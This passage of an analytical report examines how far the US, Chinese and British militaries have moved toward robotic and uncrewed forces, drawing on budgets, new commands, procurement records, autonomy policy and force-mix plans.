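|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $225.9 million | Received | DefenseScoop |
| 2027 | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $54.6 billion | Requested | DefenseScoop |
| 2027 | All drone and counter-drone lines | almost $74 billion | Requested | Inside Government Contracts |
| 2027 | Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | $3 billion extra | In the Senate committee's bill | Senate Appropriations Committee |
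| 2027 | Drones and counter-drone systems | $6.2 billion | In the Senate committee's bill | Senate Appropriations Committee |

Congress had passed no defence funding for fiscal 2027 by mid-August, according to *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request* (Daniels, 2026). The Senate bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026), was still a draft on 15 November. Eight days later, Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the bill, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. He expected total defence spending to end up closer to $1 trillion than to the $1.5 trillion the administration wanted, according to *Coons* (Beinart, 2026).

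The Senate committee objects to paying for lasting needs with one-time money, because that gives manufacturers no reason to build factories, but it doesn't object to drones themselves. It also notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of the money from the 2025 reconciliation law almost a year after Congress passed it. An extra $3 billion would still be 13 times what the Group received in 2026. But the same bill adds $4.1 billion for 25 more piloted F-35 fighters.

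### The Autonomous Warfare Command

The plan for a new command grew quickly in 2026. In April Southern Command, which covers Latin America, began setting up an autonomous warfare command, and Hegseth told Congress that he would soon announce a "sub-unified" command, one beneath an existing combatant command. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee went further with an authorization bill that would let the Pentagon create a full combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. Novelly (2026) reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* that a four-star general would lead the effort.

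On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command at the Marine base in Quantico, Virginia. *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that it would be the military's 12th combatant command. Hegseth said it would have a four-star commander and, in Vincent's account, "service-like authorities" to speed up the adoption of robots across the force. The closest model is Special Operations Command, which buys some of its own equipment and draws its people from all the services. Ukraine, by contrast, made its drone forces a separate branch.

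The Pentagon aims to establish the command by 1 October 2027 but needs legislation from Congress to do so. Until then, an interim team called Project Agincourt will try having soldiers, engineers and companies adapt equipment together and giving front-line units more say over spending. Hegseth put Owen West and Max Strasiser in charge of the team. West directs the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and Strasiser is a senior enlisted Navy SEAL.

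Hegseth also told each military department to phase in new occupational specialties for autonomous warfare. This may prove more important than the command itself, because a specialty brings its own training, promotions and permanent posts. A soldier who learns to fly drones as a side task can go back to other duties at the next posting.

In October, Hegseth added that each service would set up its own component command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. But the start-up money is supposed to come from the reconciliation bill that Coons thinks Congress has no time to pass. A month before Coons spoke, Myers (2026) reported doubts about the bill in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

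### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, in what the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. American forces used LUCAS in combat for the first time. It is a one-way attack drone that costs about $35,000 and is modelled on Iran's Shahed. They also used Reaper drones to watch and strike targets on land, and Iran shot down several of the Reapers. But crewed bombers and fighters, along with Tomahawk cruise missiles, carried out most of the strikes.

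US Central Command gave totals of targets hit but not what share drones had struck. The Senate committee's response offers an indirect measure. The committee wrote that the year's operations had shown the excellence of American troops and "exquisite systems", the Pentagon's term for its most expensive weapons, but also how small US munitions stocks were. Its bill provides $40.6 billion for nine types of missile, including Tomahawks and Patriot interceptors, more than six times what it lists for drones and counter-drone systems.

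The uncrewed share of the strikes depends on whether a cruise missile counts as a robot. A Tomahawk missile and a LUCAS drone both fly themselves to a target and explode. The Department of Defense's 2007 definition of an unmanned vehicle included expendable craft but excluded cruise missiles, so only the LUCAS qualifies under it. Counting Tomahawks would make the uncrewed share much higher, but it would also mean that the United States had been using robots on a large scale since the Gulf War of 1991 and that Milley was predicting something that had already happened.

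Hegseth nevertheless concluded that the United States needs more drones. He cited Ukraine and Epic Fury when he told Congress in April that the country had to make both the best expensive drones and swarms of cheap ones, and learn to defeat enemy drones.

### What the rules require of people

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, because a commander might exercise that judgment by choosing the area, time and kinds of target before launch, and then leave the weapon to find and attack targets on its own.

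For most weapons that can do this, the directive requires senior officials to give approval before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need. The directive also exempts some defensive weapons that people supervise, because an incoming rocket leaves little time for a decision. The Army's C-RAM gun, for instance, detects and fires at rockets and mortar shells without a person directing each shot. It had made more than 300 intercepts by early 2016, according to Holland Michel and Gettinger.

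The directive does not ban fully autonomous weapons, and this became the subject of a public dispute in February 2026. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in such weapons, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, reached at about the same time, cited the January 2023 version of the directive, so the policy had not changed by then. By June, lawmakers had proposed several measures to restrict or expand the military's use of AI, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

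Remotely operated machines count towards Milley's forecast, but they do little to reduce the number of troops if each drone needs its own pilot. A larger reduction would require one person to supervise many machines, which takes the kind of autonomy that the directive regulates.

### How robotic the American military is

Counted by platforms, the uncrewed share of the U.S. military again depends on whether small drones are included. The United States has roughly 13,000 crewed military aircraft, and the 30,000 drones of the first Drone Dominance order would outnumber them by more than two to one. Without small drones, only a few hundred uncrewed aircraft remain, such as Reapers and the Army's Gray Eagles, and they make up a few percent of the total. The uncrewed share is also tiny among large warships and close to zero among ground combat vehicles, a third of which Congress wanted to be uncrewed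 by 2015.

Spending is easier to estimate. The Senate committee's bill provides $488.6 billion for procurement, research and development, and the $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems is 1.3 percent of that. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the services pay for some uncrewed aircraft and vessels through other budget lines. If Congress replaced the $6.2 billion with the full $74 billion request, the share would rise to about 13 percent, part of which would pay for counter-drone systems.

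No comparable figure exists for combat effects, but in Iran the share was probably well below a third, unless cruise missiles count. Drones could account for a larger share against an enemy with weaker air defences, as Predators and Reapers did for years in Pakistan and Yemen.

The Pentagon doesn't publish a count of posts across the services that involve working with uncrewed systems. A third of the active-duty force would be about 430,000 people, almost as many as the whole active Army. The new specialties should eventually make such posts easier to count.

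Milley also expected the number of troops to fall, but it has barely changed so far. Congress authorised 1.317 million active-duty troops for fiscal 2023, 1.277 million for fiscal 2025 and 1.303 million for fiscal 2026. The authorised number fell during the worst recruiting slump since the draft ended in 1973 and rose again once recruiting recovered. For 2027 the Senate committee's bill sets aside $202.9 billion for the pay and benefits of service members and their families, about 33 times what it lists for drones and counter-drone systems.

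## China and Britain

Milley was thinking of competition with China when he urged the United States to hurry. The Chinese government has set dates for modernising its forces but publishes little about their equipment. Britain, which spends far less on defence, publishes far more, including the mix of crewed and uncrewed equipment it wants for its army.

### "Intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military writers divide modernisation into three stages. Mechanisation gave armies engines and armour, and "informatisation" gave them networks, sensors and precision weapons. In the third, "intelligentisation", the whole force would use AI for tasks ranging from sorting intelligence to controlling weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon".

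According to the US Department of Defense's latest annual assessment of China's forces, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025), China expects the next revolution in military affairs when militaries "fully integrate artificial intelligence, big data, advanced computing, and other technologies" (quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*). Milley likewise expected an early advantage from combining these technologies. Pentagon analysts judge that China is still developing the concepts and equipment it would need, and that it is studying the war in Ukraine for useful ways to use AI and drones.

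The Communist Party aims to make faster progress on all three stages together by 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). It aims to largely complete military modernisation by 2035 and to have a "world-class" military by mid-century. The Pentagon links the 2027 goals to preparations for taking Taiwan by force, according to The Washington Times (2025).

The 2035 date falls inside Milley's window, but none of the three dates has a target for the share of the force that should be robotic. An intelligentized force could consist mostly of crewed ships and aircraft whose commanders plan with AI. A drone that a soldier steers by video counts towards Milley's forecast but does little to advance China's goal of intelligentization. China also plans to build six more aircraft carriers by 2035, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, and each will need a crew of thousands.

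### In service, in trials and on parade

China has flown large military drones for years. Those in service include the GJ-2, an armed propeller aircraft similar to the American Reaper, and the WZ-7, a high-altitude reconnaissance drone. Japan's defence ministry regularly reports Chinese drones passing near the country's southern islands. China's air force has also turned retired J-6 fighters, a 1950s design, into drones.

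China first paraded the GJ-11, a stealthy jet drone, in 2019. In November 2025 the air force released film of one flying in formation with a crewed J-20 fighter, but this does not prove that a squadron could use it in combat. Other projects were clearly still in trials at the end of 2025. The *Sichuan*, a crewed assault ship with a catapult that can launch drones, began sea trials that November, and the Jiutian, a large drone meant to release smaller ones, made its first flight in December. On land, Chinese troops took a robot dog with a rifle on its back to an exercise in Cambodia in 2024, and state television has shown four-legged "wolf" robots in infantry drills.

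At the Beijing parade of 3 September 2025, China displayed uncrewed systems for land, sea and air. They included several jet drones designed to fly with crewed fighters or fight other aircraft, two very large robot submarines, and ground vehicles for scouting, assault and mine clearance. Officials said everything on parade was in active service. Outsiders can confirm this for the older drones, which have been sighted for years. But the parade was the first clear public view of the new jets and submarines, and a vehicle on a trailer could be a production model, a prototype or a mock-up.

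According to FlightGlobal, the Pentagon's previous report, published in December 2024, found that the Chinese air force was rapidly catching up with the US Air Force in producing and fielding uncrewed aircraft. The US Air Force is a low standard of comparison, because so few of its larger aircraft are uncrewed.

### What procurement records can reveal

Some units of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) publish some of their tenders and contracts, and researchers have used these to learn what the PLA buys beyond what it shows in parades. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. Autonomous vehicles were among the most common purchases. They estimated that the PLA was spending over $1.6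 billion a year on AI, a small part of its budget. A 2025 study from the same centre found 2,857 AI-related contract awards in 2023 and 2024, many of them to firms and universities outside the traditional state arms industry.

Such records omit secret contracts, which presumably cover many of the most advanced weapons, and a tender shows only what an office wants to buy. Reuters found a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but could not establish whether they had been delivered.

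Chinese experts have doubts too. Sam Bresnick, also at the Georgetown centre, read 64 Chinese-language journal articles for a 2024 study and found concerns about poor data, weak networks and whether commanders could trust AI systems.

Nobody outside China can say how well its drones would work against an enemy that jams them and shoots back. The PLA has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, and its leaders complain of "peace disease", the softness that comes from years without combat. For *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) interviewed military operators from countries including the United States, Japan, India and Taiwan about their encounters with Chinese forces. Peacetime encounters can show how a crew handles its aircraft, but not how many drones would get through in a war. The number of Chinese units that have drones is also uncertain. In its 2024 report,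 the Pentagon counted about 3,150 Chinese military aircraft, excluding trainers and drones.

### Carter's 30,000 robots

General Sir Nick Carter, Milley's British counterpart as chief of the defence staff, made a similar forecast three years earlier. In November 2020 he told Sky News that Britain might have "an army of 120,000, of which 30,000 might be robots", and added "who knows?" He was describing a force designed for the 2030s and included remotely controlled machines as well as autonomous ones, according to The Independent's *Thousands of ‘robot soldiers’ could be fighting in British army*. He stressed that he was not setting a target (The National Interest's *Could the British Army Soon Be Manned by Robot Soldiers?*).

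Carter's figure is a quarter, the bottom of the range Milley gave in 2024, but it doesn't fit any of the four yardsticks because it adds people and machines together, counting each robot as one soldier. Britain now wants at least 100,000 soldiers, including reserves, and would need about 33,000 robots to match Carter's ratio. It is unclear whether a 250-gram quadcopter should count as one of those robots.

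A week earlier the head of the Army, General Sir Mark Carleton-Smith, had said he wanted teams of humans and machines to be commonplace by 2025, with an armoured vehicle serving as the "mothership" for a group of robots, according to The Defense Post's *Quarter of British Soldiers Could Be Robots By 2030s, Top General Says*. In the summer of 2026 the government was still setting aside money to "commence" the rapid development and production of uncrewed ground vehicles.

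### The 20-40-40 mix

The UK government's Strategic Defence Review, published in June 2025, says in its chapter on land forces that a "20-40-40" mix is "likely to be necessary". Crewed platforms would make up 20 percent and control the rest. Another 40 percent would be reusable platforms, such as drones that survive repeated missions. The last 40 percent would be "consumables", which include rockets, shells and missiles as well as one-way attack drones.

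The mix applies only to the Army, and its 80 percent includes ordinary ammunition as well as uncrewed systems, so the common description of it as a plan for armed forces that are 80 percent uncrewed is wrong. The chapters on the Royal Navy and Royal Air Force (RAF) call for more uncrewed systems without giving percentages, and RUSI's *The Strategic Defence Review and the Challenge of Turning Ambition into Action* criticises the lack of a force mix for the RAF.

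The Review never states what its percentages measure. They make the most sense as rough shares of fighting power, though the Army would still have to say how it measures that. They can't be shares of all items, if shells count. Britain's three main armoured programmes, Ajax, Boxer and Challenger 3, cover about 1,360 crewed vehicles. If those were the 20 percent, the Army would have about 2,720 consumables, or two shells, missiles or one-way drones per vehicle, and would run out on the first morning of a war. The percentages aren't shares of spending either. *UK Chief of General Staff pitches British Army Growth through Transformation* (Fiorenza, 2025) reports that General Sir Roly Walker, then head of the Army, wanted half the money to go to the crewed 20 percent and half to everything else. They also can't be shares of personnel, because the consumables include shells.

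The reusable 40 percent is the most useful number for testing Milley's forecast. Excluding consumables, two-thirds of the Army's platforms would be uncrewed, twice the third Milley forecast, because it would have two reusable uncrewed platforms for every crewed one. The Review gives no deadline for the mix, but the government treats the whole Review as a ten-year blueprint, which would mean about 2035. The Review also says the Army will still need armoured vehicles and attack helicopters to take and hold ground.

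### What Britain has funded and fielded

When the Review appeared, the government promised more than £4 billion for autonomous systems during the current Parliament (UK government's *Major £5 billion technology investment accelerates UK defence innovation*). A year later the UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) raised this to over £5 billion for the four years to 2030. The two sums overlap, so they shouldn't be added together. The plan lists these among the main programmes:

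| Programme | Funding to 2030 | Intended result |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Navy fleet | at least £1.3 billion | A prototype uncrewed missile vessel and large robot submarines by 2030 |
| Autonomous mine hunting | £1.1 billion | The next phase of a joint programme with France |
| Land Lethality Pipeline | £400 million | Cheap expendable systems and weapons, mainly for the Army |
| Project Corvus | £310 million | Army surveillance, including a successor to the Watchkeeper drone |
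| Collaborative combat aircraft | £300 million | A demonstrator in flight by 2030 |
| Project Nyx | £220 million | Up to 24 armed drones to work with Apache helicopters |
| One-way attack drones | at least £210 million | Low-cost, long-range attack drones and munitions |
| Uncrewed ground vehicles | £150 million | A start on rapid development and production |

Most of this money will buy prototypes and small fleets. Meanwhile, according to Janes, a Ministry of Defence official told reporters, "We're spending like crazy" on Boxer, Ajax and Challenger 3. The plan's foreword lists £1.6 billion of new investment for the Army's drones and for Asgard, a project that uses AI to find and strike targets. That is about 8 percent of the £19.2 billion for land equipment, far below Walker's half. Adding the whole £11.1 billion munitions budget, which covers all three services, to both figures would raise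 the share to 42 percent but would not add any drones.

British forces have received only a modest amount of new equipment as of late 2026. In September, the UK Ministry of Defence's *New 'spy' drones to give Army greater powers on the battlefield* (2026) announced new surveillance drones, and Cawley (2026), in *British Army spends £16 million on 1,000 small drones*, reported an order of 1,000 for £16 million, or about £16,000 each. The government estimates that Ukraine uses roughly 200,000 drones a month (UK government's *UK drone transformation to strengthen armed forces*). At that rate, 1,000 would last less than four hours, though the British drones are meant to return from missions. In November, the Army spent another £25 million on hundreds more drones and on electronic warfare equipment, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Army buys hundreds more drones and electronic warfare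 kit* (2026).

The Royal Navy is sending drone boats to the multinational mission in the Strait of Hormuz, and the RAF has ordered 16 Protector drones, the successors to its Reapers. Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, reports that hundreds of soldiers used Asgard's digital targeting network in an exercise in May 2026. The network increased the Army's use of AI, but not necessarily its use of robots.

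General Sir Richard Barrons, who co-wrote the Review, thinks the Army has "a great narrative" and knows what it would do to fight in the new way, but Forces News' *Strategic Defence Review hailed as transformative* also reports problems. Political turnover won't help. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), a summary by the campaign group Drone Wars UK, records that Britain had three defence secretaries in the summer of 2026. The ministry must report progress every year, starting by July 2027.

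### China and Britain on the four yardsticks

| Yardstick | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Gap: no public total for drones | Over a third only if small drones count; no official total |
| Personnel posts | Gap | Gap |
| Equipment spending | Gap | About 4% of planned capital spending |
| Combat effects | Gap: no recent war | Gap: no published figures |

When platforms are counted, Britain's result depends on whether quadcopters are included, as America's does. Britain's 1,000 small drones would make up 42 percent of a total that included the 1,360 vehicles in its main armoured programmes. Among larger aircraft, the RAF has 16 Protector drones and about 150 Typhoon and F-35 fighters. With 3,150 crewed aircraft, China would need almost 1,600 large drones for a third of its fleet to be uncrewed. It may have far more small drones than that, and it could certainly get them, since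 Chinese companies make most of the world's commercial drones.

Neither government publishes how many posts involve working with uncrewed systems. A third of the PLA's roughly two million active personnel is about 670,000 people, and a third of Britain's planned 73,000 regular soldiers is about 24,000. Milley expected robots to reduce the number of troops, but the Review treats 73,000 as a minimum and recommends a small increase when funding allows.

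Britain's £5 billion for autonomous systems is 4 percent of its £125 billion of planned capital spending, much of which goes on nuclear submarines and warheads. It is about 7 percent of the £76 billion for ships, land equipment, aircraft and munitions. Both percentages are rough because the plan omits some secret programmes, but they are higher than the 1.3 percent in the US Senate committee's bill. There is no way to give even a rough percentage for China. A Washington consultancy estimated in December 2026 that China now spends more than the United States on military equipment (CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026)), but a larger total does not show how much goes on uncrewed systems.

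The Royal Navy could change most in the period Milley forecast. Its six Type 45 destroyers are due to start retiring in 2035, and the government wants to replace them with uncrewed missile and radar vessels controlled by a new crewed warship. That would be close to the partly sailorless navy Milley described, but so far the government has promised only a prototype of the missile vessel by 2030.
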